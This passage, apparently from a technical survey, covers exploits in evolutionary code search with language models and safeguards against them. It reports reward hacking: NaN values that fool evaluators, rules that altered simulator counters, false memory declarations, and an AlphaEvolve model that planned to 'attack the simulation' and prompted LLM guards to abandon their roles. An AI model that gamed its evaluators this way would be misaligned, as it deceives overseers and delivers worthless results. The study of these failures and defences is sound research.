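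Preventing changes to the evaluator stops only some kinds of gaming. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) lists "meaningless progress" among the problems that expert users at Google ran into. Some programs returned an unexpected type of value, which caused the evaluation function to give them an undeserved high score.

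A program could exploit a packing evaluator with an unexpected value such as NaN ("not a number"). Suppose the evaluator rejects two circles if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. If the program gives a centre's position as NaN, the evaluator never rejects that circle, because every "less than" comparison with NaN is false, and the program can give the circle any radius. Bäuerle and colleagues use the same term for small score increases that come from chance, which are a selection effect and involve no exploit.

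### Mistake or deliberate gaming?

In their appendix, Dwivedula and colleagues call the false memory declarations "reward hacking", a common name for score exploits. The term describes the effect accurately, but the evidence suggests the declarations were a mistake. They report that all fifty rules had the fault. If so, it must have been there from the first rule, and the search had no correct declarations to select against. A programmer who adds new notes and forgets to count them will always declare too little memory, so the fact that the error raised scores is not evidence of intent.

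The main text reports the fault in only "several" rules, including the best. If that is right, it is more plausible that selection spread the fault. Listing the rules in the order the model wrote them, with each one's declared and actual memory, would show whether the fault became more common during the search.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by changing the evaluator so that under-declaring memory lowers the score, telling the model about the change, and collecting new rules without any selection. A model that had misunderstood the interface would probably keep making the mistake, while one that had been gaming the score should stop. None of the papers discussed here reports such a test.

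The clearest evidence of deliberate gaming comes from an experiment in which AlphaEvolve's programs questioned language models. Georgiev and colleagues invented a puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind a particular door. The program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it picks a door. To score a program, they had cheap language models play the guards in all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, and averaged the winnings.

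AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules. But the program averaged only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards often mishandled questions of the form "If I asked you this, would you say yes?" In its reasoning, the model that wrote the variants identified the guards as the weak point. It first tried clearer wording, which raised the average to $94. Then it proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later programs prompted the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully, and the last one averaged the full $110.

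The scores also ranked the two programs in the wrong order. The program with the correct logic scored $83, and the program that manipulated the guards scored $110. Guards who followed the puzzle's rules would have ignored the instruction, and the liar would have lied, so the higher-scoring program was the worse solution.

The model's written plan is much stronger evidence of intent than a high score, because the model wrote that it was targeting the simulation before the exploit appeared in the code. The plan doesn't show that the model would do the same in other tasks, and it may not fully describe how the model arrived at its code. In another of Georgiev and colleagues' games, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could ask simple questions of a cheap model that had access to the function. The search ended up optimising questions that made the cheap model accidentally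 reveal it. Trial and error could have produced those questions without any plan.

A second exploit that appears after the first is fixed need not mean that the model is working against the evaluator. Evolutionary searches produced repeated exploits long before language models wrote the code. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms in which the winning design put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this, the next winner also had a very low energy, but it broke a different law of physics.

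## Which safeguards make a simulator winner more likely to work when deployed?

Developers can close a loophole once they notice it, but by then the search may have found another. They can also limit in advance what variants can do, test the winner on workloads or machines that the search never used, and deploy it gradually. These safeguards catch different failures, so none replaces the others.

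### Keeping variants away from the evaluator

A variant can't rewrite its own score if it can't access the code that calculates it. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve other AI systems, runs the agent and the grader in separate containers (isolated software environments). The agent has no internet access and can't see the final test tasks. It can request scores from the grader while it works, but it submits only one candidate for the final test, which runs once and gives no feedback.

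This kind of isolation would have stopped the evolved cache rules that altered libCacheSim's counters. It would also slow the simulation, because those rules run inside the simulator, and moving them to a separate environment would mean exchanging messages for every request in a trace of millions.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested locked evaluators on language-model agents that train machine-learning models. Scoring with a clean outside copy of the evaluation code stopped agents from tampering with the score, but training code could still read the test data. Blocking access to the test data prevented those reads but not score tampering. Using both protections stopped both exploits but made runs longer. The experiments used two small models, so stronger models may attempt these exploits more or less often. The general finding should still hold, because the two protections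 cover different files.

In a code search, a recorded trace that reveals future events is the counterpart of leaked test data. *AgentServeSim* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes a simulator of servers that run AI agents. The trace records how long each answer will be and how long each outside tool will take, but the simulator hides these values from the scheduling rule until the simulated event has happened, so a variant can't use them to plan ahead.

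Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it made limited edits. In a search for ways to place models on GPUs, one program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In a search for cheap data transfers between clouds, another program left out some of the data and cut costs by 90%. Confining edits to a marked section would have left the memory limit in place, but it also makes variants less diverse. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting with limited edits and allowing rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

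Even a perfectly protected evaluator can have a bad scoring rule. One evolved load balancer got a high score by giving zero weight to 97% of the sub-networks it was supposed to spread across the chips. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every sub-network.

### Vulcan's restricted language

Vulcan, the system behind the cache example at the start, limits variants much more tightly. Dwivedula and colleagues let the search write only two kinds of function:

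- A *value* function reads the state of the system and returns one number, such as how many servers to run.
- A *rank* function scores each candidate, such as each object in a cache, and the surrounding code sorts the candidates by score.

Both are stateless, so they remember nothing between calls. But many good rules need some history, such as how often cheap machines have been available recently. Vulcan therefore provides "listeners", human-written code that keeps moving averages, percentiles and similar statistics. The language model chooses which listeners to attach and how to use their results. People still write the code that collects the raw data and carries out the decision.

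The functions are written in Anvil, a small language that has conditions, arithmetic and loops with a fixed limit. It has no pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), no arrays, no heap allocation (requests for new memory while the program runs), no recursion and no unbounded loops. Every valid Anvil program therefore has three properties:

- **Memory safety.** It can't read or write outside its own data, use memory that it has already released, or release the same memory twice.
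- **Freedom from leaks.** Its memory use can't keep growing over time.
- **Termination.** Each call eventually ends.

These guarantees also depend on the human-written listeners having the same properties, but people need to check those only once. Neither the double free from the previous section nor the false memory declaration could occur in an Anvil function, because the developer's code does the bookkeeping. A compiler turns Anvil into ordinary C in under a second, so the finished function runs without overhead.

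Anvil does not guarantee good performance. A rank function that always discards the most popular object is a valid Anvil program. A loop of a billion steps is also valid because it eventually ends, but it would be too slow for any cache to use. In 32 cache set-ups, Vulcan's rules beat all nine human-designed rules in only two and came in the top three in 13. Anvil also does not prevent a rule from overfitting to its traces or relying on a simulator's mistake.

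The restrictions do not always reduce performance. For scheduling interruptible cloud machines in one region, Vulcan saved 1.7 times as much as an unrestricted search with the same budget. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that it did better because it had less code to explore. With several regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. This may be because a value function had to decide whether to move the job before a rank function chose where, so the availability of an especially good region could not trigger a move.

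A tighter limit did much more harm in another experiment, where a standard rule picked eight objects and the evolved function only chose which of them to discard. When the standard rule was least recently used (LRU), the best evolved version cut misses by 0.05% to 7.76% relative to FIFO, almost the same as LRU alone (0.04% to 7.53%). The listeners also helped in the one-region scheduling task, where the full system saved about 2.6 times as much as a version without them.

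Developers first have to write the fixed code around the part that the search can change, which took 62 to 104 lines per task. One 74-line template served all 32 cache set-ups. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that design machine-learning methods, offers a way to decide how much code the search may change. The editable part should be just large enough to express every established strong method, and each of those methods, rewritten to fit, must reproduce its published result. A cache developer could run the same check on LRU, SIEVE and other known rules before starting a search. If one of them got the wrong miss rate, either the interface or the simulator would need fixing.

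A proof about a program's behaviour is also only as good as the model of the system it relies on. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), only formally verified controllers went on to real-world trials. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the verified controller from standard deep reinforcement learning was severely unstable on the real cart when running at 100 commands per second. Anvil's guarantees are narrower, but they concern the code itself and hold for any traffic or hardware.

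### Held-out workloads

To see how much of a winner's advantage comes from overfitting, developers can keep some traces out of the search and run the winner on them at the end. Ideally, these traces were recorded later than those used in the search, because the deployed program will also face later traffic. The check requires little beyond the data set aside, but it has to be done only once. If a developer runs 20 finalists on the held-out traces and picks the best, its score there is again partly luck.

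Evolving a program under varied conditions also helps. Cheng and colleagues found that a cloud scheduler evolved on only one pattern of machine availability did worse on new patterns than one evolved on several. They also varied how much feedback the language model received about each result. The search reduced costs by 7.7% with only the overall cost as feedback, 13.0% with the five worst cases, and 10.2% with a detailed breakdown of every trace. They attribute the smaller reduction with the detailed breakdown to overfitting.

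Held-out tests are much weaker against deliberate gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy by letting them read and edit the test files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and had language models judge from the solutions whether the agent had cheated. The judges caught nearly all the clear cases, and the held-out tests added very little.

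The results for one agent, Claude Code, show why. On the 145 problems with unambiguous answers, the published percentages imply that seven improper solutions passed every visible test. The held-out tests exposed four of them but also flagged two legitimate solutions. The other three were shortcuts that worked on most inputs, such as code that solved small cases properly and returned a fixed answer for large ones. No solution with hard-coded answers passed the held-out tests on these problems. The numbers are small, with only 12 confirmed cases for comparing the judges, and Gabor and colleagues point out that the original tests had poor coverage. More thorough held-out tests might have caught the shortcuts.

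Held-out workloads are likely to help even less against simulator exploits than held-out tests do in programming contests. A contest test compares the program's output with a correct answer, but a held-out trace normally runs in the same flawed simulator. For example, a cache rule that reports using less memory than it does gets an unfair advantage on every trace, including new ones.

Held-out workloads are still essential for measuring overfitting, which *EvilGenie* was not designed to measure. Its agents each submitted one solution per problem, while a code search picks the best of hundreds and so has far more chances to benefit from luck. The judges' success may not carry over to code search either. They looked for things like copied test answers, which are visible in the code. Judging whether a simulator's error favours a variant is harder, and Hwang and colleagues test this directly.

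### Workloads designed to make the program fail

A program can do well on average but very badly in rare cases that no recorded trace contains. Adversarial testing looks for such cases with a second search that keeps the program fixed and varies the workload.

Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, applied this to a rule that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The rule sends small flows along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. It is fast, but many small flows can fill a link that a large flow needs. An analysis program called MetaOpt finds the traffic on which the rule falls furthest short of the best possible routing. The researchers gave the language model such cases and suggestions for fixing them, and evolved separate rules for different kinds of traffic.

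The Robusta paper compares its rules with FunSearch's on a 20-node network, using 1,500 held-out traffic patterns and repeating each search 20 times. The worst shortfall of Robusta's rules was 0.5% of the original rule's, compared with 14% for FunSearch's. Robusta's rules were also better on average and about as fast. We can't attribute this gain to adversarial traffic alone, because Robusta also supplied explanations and split the problem into regions.

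The true worst case may also be worse than these figures. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the rule it analyses, and language models could not reliably write one for each new variant. Karimi and colleagues therefore found difficult traffic for the original rule and reused it throughout the search, so the search could miss new weaknesses in the evolved rules. When they moved an evolved rule to a 196-node network and searched for bad cases there, its worst shortfall was 27%, compared with 46% for the original. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the one on the 20-node network.

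Adversarial tests can also run the real code. In *AdvNet*, Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) evolved network conditions that make congestion control perform badly. Each test sets the capacity and delay over a series of time intervals, then runs Linux code over an emulated connection. The score is the performance gap between the program under test and a reference program. The search found a Linux bug that made a connection stop sending until a timer expired, and a second problem in which a connection slowed abruptly and did not recover. A simulator that contains only the algorithm would not have these bugs.

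The same method can compare an evolved program with the one it would replace. Ahmed and colleagues found conditions in which BBRv1 achieved more than five times the throughput of its successor, BBRv3. A developer who found a similar gap would have to decide whether the conditions behind it ever occur in practice. Adversarial search finds possible failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen, and a program tuned to handle very unlikely ones may perform worse under ordinary conditions.

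### Varying the simulator and using a second one

The simulator's settings are uncertain, as is the workload. Roboticists vary the settings at random so that controllers can't depend on one exact value. In computer systems, a developer can often calculate the settings at which a different candidate would win.

Suppose cache rule A misses 30% of requests and takes 3 microseconds to run, while rule B misses 32% and takes 0.5. If each miss costs L microseconds, then

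average time for A = 3 + 0.30L
average time for B = 0.5 + 0.32L

A is faster only if a miss takes more than 125 microseconds. If the developer knows that a miss takes at least 200, the exact time doesn't affect the choice. If it could be anywhere between 80 and 200, measuring it is more useful than simulating another thousand variants.

Running every variant under five settings takes five times as much computation, so it may be better to vary settings only for the leading variants. Varying settings also can't reveal a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Rajib and colleagues compared their simulator with real GPU servers in 20 set-ups and found the largest error, 5.5%, on Nvidia's B200 GPUs when requests were rare. The real server took about 60 milliseconds to wake up after being idle, and the simulator didn't model this delay.

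A second simulator may contain the missing mechanism. It can also reduce error by averaging. If k simulators have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

standard deviation of the average error = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If each simulator's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points, averaging two simulators with independent errors reduces it to 1.41 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two simulators reduces it only to 1.73 points, and adding more simulators cannot reduce it below 1.41.

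Simulators with different names often share components. AgentServeSim is built on LLMServingSim 2.0, which uses ASTRA-Sim to model communication between chips. If all three agreed about communication delays, that would be weak evidence that the delays were right. Two simulators that replay the same unrepresentative trace will also agree for the wrong reason.

Even an inaccurate second simulator can expose an exploit, provided it doesn't share code with the first. A program that owes its score to a bug in one simulator will probably lose its lead in another. Most of the effort goes into building the second simulator and connecting it to the evolved code. This safeguard is supported more by reasoning than by measurements from code searches, so a developer who has the resources for only a second simulator or a few real trials should usually choose the trials.

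### Trying several finalists on the real system

A real-system trial covers everything the simulator leaves out, at least under the conditions of the trial. The difficulty is deciding how many variants to try. Suppose a search produces five finalists, with these gains over the current program in percentage points:

| Finalist | Simulated gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 8.5 | 6 |
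| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 7.5 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 4 |

A developer who tests only the top finalist gets a gain of 3. Testing the top two finds B and raises the gain to 6. The other three trials would add nothing here, though the developer can't know that beforehand.

One trial is not enough to test the simulator's ranking. Finalist A lost 6 points in the first trial, but subtracting 6 from every finalist's score leaves their order unchanged, so A still comes first. B lost only 2.5 points in its trial, so the loss varies. Finalist C would have to lose less than 2 points to beat B, which is possible but less likely than not. Stopping after B's trial is reasonable if trials are expensive.

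Finalists should also differ from one another. The five top-scoring variants may all descend from one parent and exploit the same simulator flaw, in which case all five trials would fail for the same reason. Choosing the best variant from each of several families sacrifices a little simulated performance but makes the tests more varied.

Dwivedula and colleagues tested three memory-management rules, each evolved on a single program using the imitation of slow memory described earlier. They ran the rules without further tuning on a machine with actual slow memory. The gain of up to 14% mentioned earlier was measured on this real hardware, unlike Vulcan's gains for caches and cloud scheduling. The rule that achieved it matched the best human-designed rule on the other three programs. Another rule reached only 96% of the human-designed rule's performance on the program it had evolved on.

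Trials need enough repetitions to detect the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each program needs roughly

n = 16σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The policies that Rajib and colleagues evolved improved average completion time by 0.5% in one task and 2.8% in another. If real runs varied by 2%, a trial would need about 8 runs of each program to detect the larger gain and about 256 to detect the smaller one. Both gains are below the simulator's largest error of 5.5%, so the simulator can establish them only if most of its error is the same for the old and new policies.

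If trials are noisy, the finalist that looks best may again be partly lucky. Ahmed and colleagues had this problem when choosing the most damaging network conditions, because the same test gave different results each time. Using part of the budget to rerun the leading candidates led to choices 26% better than taking the highest score. A developer still needs fresh runs to estimate the gain of a winner chosen this way.

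The trial should also include the rest of the system. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) takes GPU routines that looked fast when timed alone and reruns them as part of neural network training. It counts a routine as gamed if it crashes there or keeps less than half of its speedup. A routine that wasn't gamed could also fail this test, for example because other work competes for the same memory, but it would be no more useful in deployment. For physical systems, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists effects that success in a simulator can't rule out, such as sensor noise, hardware wear and calibration errors.

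### More simulation or more trials?

Multi-fidelity optimization combines quick, rough evaluations with slower, more accurate ones. AlphaEvolve's cascade is a simple version, and the robots' transferability approach is a more elaborate one. Cheng and colleagues propose starting with cost formulas, then moving through increasingly detailed simulators and emulators to the real system. They present this as an open challenge and don't measure how much it would help.

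The earlier model can illustrate how to divide a budget between simulations and trials. True gains and simulator errors again both have a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose a trial measures a variant's true gain exactly but uses as much of the budget as simulating 100 variants, and the total budget is the equivalent of 600 simulations. The developer tests the highest-scoring variants in trials and chooses the one that performs best there.

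| Variants simulated | Finalists tried | Average real gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.6 |

Spending a third to two-thirds of the budget on trials gives the best results, and the exact share within that range hardly matters. A single trial doesn't improve the choice, but it replaces an inflated estimate with a real measurement.

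Exploits make trials far more useful. If 1 variant in 500 has an exploit that always puts it at the top but has no real benefit, the plan without trials falls from 4.4 points to 1.3. The plan with 300 variants and three trials falls only from 4.9 to 4.6, because the trials usually include at least one variant without the exploit. This assumes exploits arise independently. If they spread from parent to child, the three finalists could all have the same one, which is another reason to choose them from different families.

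Trials can also improve the simulator, as they did in the PostgreSQL project, which is a reason to run some of them during the search. A trial at the end can reject a bad winner, but only after the search has spent computation on related candidates.

### Staged rollout

A trial on a few test machines can miss problems that depend on real users, rare requests or the size of the whole service. In a staged rollout, operators give the new program a small share of the work, compare it with the old program running at the same time on similar machines, and increase the share in steps. They decide in advance which results will stop the rollout, and keep the old program ready to take over. According to Ahmed and colleagues, changes made by operators are the leading cause of incidents in cloud services, so a staged rollout is useful for any new code, evolved or not.

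Operators should monitor more than the fitness score. If a program scored well by neglecting a duty the score doesn't measure, the neglect will show up in other measures, such as memory use, abandoned jobs or the slowest 1% of responses.

The early stages have to last long enough to catch rare faults. If the new program receives 1% of the traffic in a service that handles 10,000 requests a second, the earlier fault that occurs once in ten million requests appears about every 28 hours. A one-hour stage has less than a 4% chance of catching it, and a three-day stage has about a 93% chance. Small slowdowns are also hard to detect. Ahmed and colleagues mention that Meta tries to catch slowdowns with a median size of 0.14%. If daily results varied by 2% between machines, the formula above would require about 3,300 machine-days in each group.

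Some effects appear only near the end of a rollout, such as customers competing for the same cheap cloud machines once they all use the same scheduler. Switching back to the old program doesn't always undo the damage. It can restore the old response times once the cache has refilled, but it can't reverse a missed deadline or repair data that a memory fault has corrupted.

Operators can use an evolved rule more safily when they can check its decisions before acting on them. Karimi and colleagues suggest running several routing rules in parallel and using whichever produces the best plan. If the old rule is always one of them and the comparison is accurate, a plan worse than the old rule's will never reach the network. This takes extra computation for every decision. It suits traffic planning much better than caching, where a rule must choose which object to discard within microseconds and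 the choice can be judged only later.

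## Can language models judge when a simulator's error changes the right choice?

Every simulator leaves something out, so a flaw alone isn't enough reason to reject the design the simulator favours. If a language model could read a simulator's code and work out which flaws change the winning design, developers could save their real-system trials for those cases. Hwang and colleagues built SIRIS, mentioned earlier for its paired test problems, to test whether current models can do this.

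### The same flaw on two workloads

They started with a simulator of the computers that run language models and treated its predictions as correct. They then made seven versions of it, each with one computation changed. One version bases its prediction for a batch of requests on the largest request alone instead of on all of them.

Another alteration matters when a system answers several questions about the same document. One GPU has read the document and holds the results in memory. The system can write all the answers on that GPU, or copy the results to other GPUs and split the work among them. Each GPU sends data through a single network connection, so simultaneous copies slow each other down. The altered simulator gives every pair of GPUs its own connection, which makes copying look faster than it is.

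The table shows the two best of the four candidate designs. The figures are the time, in seconds, within which 95% of requests finish.

| Design | Workload 1, altered | Workload 1, original | Workload 2, altered | Workload 2, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the answers over other GPUs | 2.83 | 3.03 | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Stay on the first GPU | 3.47 | 3.47 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

On workload 1, the altered simulator puts spreading ahead by 0.64 seconds. Correcting the flaw adds 0.20 seconds to spreading's time, so spreading still wins. Workload 2 has a document twice as long, so there is more data to copy. Spreading leads by only 0.17 seconds and the correction adds 0.41, so staying on the first GPU becomes the better choice. To tell these cases apart, a language model has to compare the missing delay with spreading's lead as well as notice that the delay is missing.

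Hwang and colleagues call a problem *upheld* if the altered simulator still leads to the right design, and *overturned* if it doesn't. Each of the 29 pairs has one problem of each kind, for a total of 58. Besides the document problems, the set includes problems about which machine should handle a request and how much of a prompt a machine should process at a time.

### Scoring the choices

Thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models attempted every problem three times. They could read the system's specification, the designs, the workload, and the altered simulator's code and predictions, but could not run code. Nobody told them about the alteration. Each model first recommended a design, and was then asked to review its choice and name any flaw it considered important.

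If U is the percentage of upheld problems a model gets right and O the percentage of overturned ones, its *judgment* J and *disposition* D are

J = (U + O) / 2

D = (U − O) / 2

A positive D means the model does better when the simulator is right. A model that always follows the simulator solves every upheld problem and no overturned one, so J = (100 + 0)/2 = 50 and D = +50. A model that always rejects the simulator's recommendation fails every upheld problem, so its J can't exceed 50 either. Picking one of the four designs at random gives a J of about 25.

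The table gives the final choices of selected models. The last column counts the attempts in which a model solved both problems of a pair, out of 87 (29 pairs, three attempts each).

| Model | U | O | J | D | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 32 |
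| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 | 30 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 | 2 |
| Always follow the simulator | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 | 0 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved more than half of the pairs. Several of the others did little better than they would have by following the simulator. The gap between the top two and the rest is too large to be due to chance on these problems, but the 87 attempts reuse 29 pairs and seven flaws, so they are weaker evidence about other flaws than 87 separate pairs would be.

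Without any of the simulator's files, the thirteen models had J scores between 20 and 37, close to guessing. With the original simulator, twelve scored at least 97 and Grok 4.7 scored 90. So even a flawed simulator helped every model, whereas *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading feedback can leave agents worse off than no feedback. The results may differ because each SIRIS simulator is wrong in only one computation and still recommends the right design on half of the problems.

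Much of the help came from the code and settings. Hwang and colleagues gave two models these files without the simulator's predictions or its records of each run. GPT-6.1 Sol had a J of 89, compared with 86 when it had everything, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a J of 59, compared with 63.

### Finding the flaw is not enough

A separate language model checked which responses had identified the altered computation. The published counts add up to 1,238 such responses, of which 319 (26%) still recommended the wrong design. In 190 of those, the model being tested kept a recommendation that the flaw had invalidated. In 102 it abandoned a valid recommendation, and in 27 it rejected a bad one but picked another wrong design.

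The strongest models mostly erred by abandoning valid recommendations, the opposite of the weaker models' mistake. This accounted for 25 of the 29 wrong choices that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made after finding the flaw. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes the more familiar failure, in which agents question a corrupted result, sometimes mention the correct value, and still give the corrupted answer without a warning.

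The published conversations suggest that the better decisions came from estimating the size of the error. On workload 1 in the document example, GPT-6.1 Sol worked out that the shared connection would raise the spreading design's time to about 3.03 seconds, which matches the original simulator's result, and kept that design. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same flaw on both workloads. On workload 2, it estimated a corrected time of 2.02 seconds and rightly switched designs. On workload 1, it claimed there would be severe contention, gave no estimate, and switched to the worse design.

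A small experiment supports this explanation. Hwang and colleagues changed the review request to ask whether the flaw affected all the candidates equally and whether there was evidence that it overturned one candidate's lead. Models solved 37 of 60 pair attempts with this request, compared with 31 with the standard one. On a second set of pairs, they solved 37 compared with 30. Most of the improvement came from keeping valid recommendations. Each set had only five pairs, but the change is just a sentence or two of advice and would be easy to test elsewhere.

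### Telling the model to look, and to look again

Many models rarely read the altered code before making their first choice, so Hwang and colleagues told three models to read the simulator's code and check it against the specification before recommending anything. The table shows the results for two of them. The third, GPT-6.1 Sol, already read the code and hardly changed.

| Model and prompt | Flaw identified (of 174) | Upheld solved (of 87) | Overturned solved (of 87) |
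|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 112 | 76 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to inspect | 166 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, standard | 82 | 86 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, told to inspect | 123 | 78 | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's J rose from 63 to 68, while Luna's fell from 59 to 57. Both models found more flaws and rejected the simulator more often, including when it was right. The instruction may have caused some of this by implying that the code and specification disagreed.

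The review had better results overall. Together, the thirteen models corrected 179 choices and made 50 new errors. GPT-6 Astra restored 14 valid recommendations that it had abandoned in its first answer and gave up only one. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, which raised its J by 12 points. But GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 choices and made 15 new errors, for a gain of one point.

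It's hard to say how much of the gain came from reconsidering. The review also gave the models more computation, a chance to open files they had skipped, and a hint that the simulator might have limitations. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code in 4% of its first answers but in 80% of complete conversations. A second independent attempt with the same amount of computation would be a fairer comparison, but Hwang and colleagues did not run one.

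### When should a model overrule the simulator?

Hwang and colleagues designed SIRIS so that the simulator's recommendation is overturned in half of the problems. If simulators usually pick the right winner in practice, a model that often rejects valid recommendations could do more harm than good, even with a J well above 50.

Let p be the share of decisions that a simulator's flaws overturn, and write U and O as fractions. Following the simulator is right in 1 − p of cases, and using the model's choice is right in (1 − p)U + pO. The model is therefore more often right than the simulator if

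p > (1 − U) / (1 − U + O)

This threshold is 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect the code raised its threshold to 31%, so although the instruction improved its J, it would make the model less useful when the simulator is mostly reliable. The review lowered GPT-6 Astra's threshold from 19% to 7.5%.

These thresholds weight all mistakes equally. For the eight models with loss measurements, abandoning a valid recommendation after finding the flaw raised the 95% response time by a median of 14%, while keeping an invalid one raised it by 24%. Weighting mistakes by the slowdown they cause would lower the thresholds somewhat.

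SIRIS doesn't estimate p for simulators in ordinary use. In an evolutionary search, p is probably higher than in a comparison of designs that people chose in advance, because the search favours variants that benefit from the simulator's errors. SIRIS doesn't run a search, though. Its models choose among four fixed designs, and they might do worse with several hundred similar variants whose scores differ by less than the flaw's effect.

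The flaws are also unusually easy to find. Hwang and colleagues put one flaw in each problem, used only flaws that a reader could detect by comparing the code with the specification, and dropped problems that could not be settled from the files. A real simulator may have several flaws, and a missing effect such as the GPU wake-up delay described earlier may not appear in any file.

### The reference is another simulator

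SIRIS counts a choice as correct if it agrees with the original simulator, which is only a model of real machines. *LLMServingSim 2.0* (2026) reports average errors of about 2% against real GPU servers for a simulator from the same family. An error of that size would not reverse the results in the document example, where the winners lead by 13% and 14%. However, SIRIS uses its own adapted simulator, and errors on particular designs can be larger than the average.

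Hwang and colleagues also ran a small test on two A100 GPUs. They compared four rules for choosing which request a server works on next, including first come, first served and a rule that favours short prompts. They ran each rule eight times on the same 144 requests.

With the short-prompt rule, 95% of users had received the first word of a reply within 2.24 seconds on average, and the rule had the lowest time in all eight runs. It beat the next-best rule by 6.38 to 6.94 seconds (95% confidence interval). The original and altered simulators had both recommended it, so the test couldn't show which of them to trust.

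The rule that favours the requests it has processed least produced the most tokens per second on average. The interval for its lead ran from 3.33 tokens per second slower to 25.69 faster, so it is uncertain which rule is actually fastest. A more useful test would run both recommended designs on the GPUs for a problem where the two simulators disagree. Without such a test, SIRIS has no example of a model improving real performance by rejecting a simulator's recommendation.

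### Predicting performance without a simulator

If language models could predict performance well enough on their own, a simulator's flaws would matter less. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 20 design tasks for processors, memory, AI chips and the networks between them. In the hardest setting, an agent received information about the workload but had no access to a simulator. It had to write its own performance model, use it to compare designs, and submit one. A hidden simulator then scored that design against a baseline.

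With repeated simulator feedback, all four agents matched or beat the baseline on average, and the best averaged 1.75 times its performance. Without feedback, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.21 times the baseline, and the other three averaged between 0.45 and 0.72 times. Of 56 designs that ran and met all the constraints, 31 were worse than the baseline, including 19 that the agent had expected to beat it.

The agents' median prediction errors were between 81% and 99%. For choosing a design, though, the order matters more. Wang and colleagues measured it with Kendall's rank correlation:

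τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

GPT-5.5's median τ was 0.20, which means its model ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results ranged from a perfect ordering for one memory component to an exactly reversed ordering for a cache system.

Only 3 of GPT-5.5's 20 performance models (15%) passed the benchmark's test, which requires a τ of at least 0.6. This pass rate understates GPT-5.5's ranking ability, because 11 of the 17 failures did not produce enough usable data to calculate τ. Three of the nine models with enough data passed. Each agent also had only one run per task and setting, and the strongest SIRIS models are newer than GPT-5.5.

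Being able to run the simulator seems to help agents much more. In another setting, the agents received the simulator's source code and had to set up their own experiments. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.88 times the baseline, slightly better than with the ready-made feedback. For one AI chip, it had only matched the baseline with the ready-made feedback, but here it wrote a script to try many configurations and found a design 18.75 times as good as the baseline. SIRIS did not let models run code, so it may understate how well they could judge a flaw if they could correct it and rerun the simulator.

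Language models' predictions can still help decide what to measure. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which of eight broad ranges each of 480 GPU programs' speedup over a reference program would fall into. They compared the predictions with measurements on A100 GPUs. Measuring only a model's top choices recovered 80% to 93% of the best available speedup, depending on the model, averaged over measurement limits from 1% to 50% of the programs.

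The larger budgets inflate this average, since even a random half of the programs would have a 50% chance of including the fastest. But one small model's top 1% still contained programs within 30% of the best. On most tasks, a search using this model's predictions also found faster programs than a search with the same number of GPU measurements and no predictions. This is easier than the task in ArchEval, because the model only has to get a good program onto a shortlist, and GPU measurements then determine which program is fastest.

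The models were much worse at estimating how reliable their predictions were. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 40 to 62 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked the programs best, had the largest gap. Khan and colleagues trained one model to give more accurate probabilities, which reduced its gap by about 11 points. A search that measured only the programs for which a model reported low confidence would still skip many that the model had misjudged.
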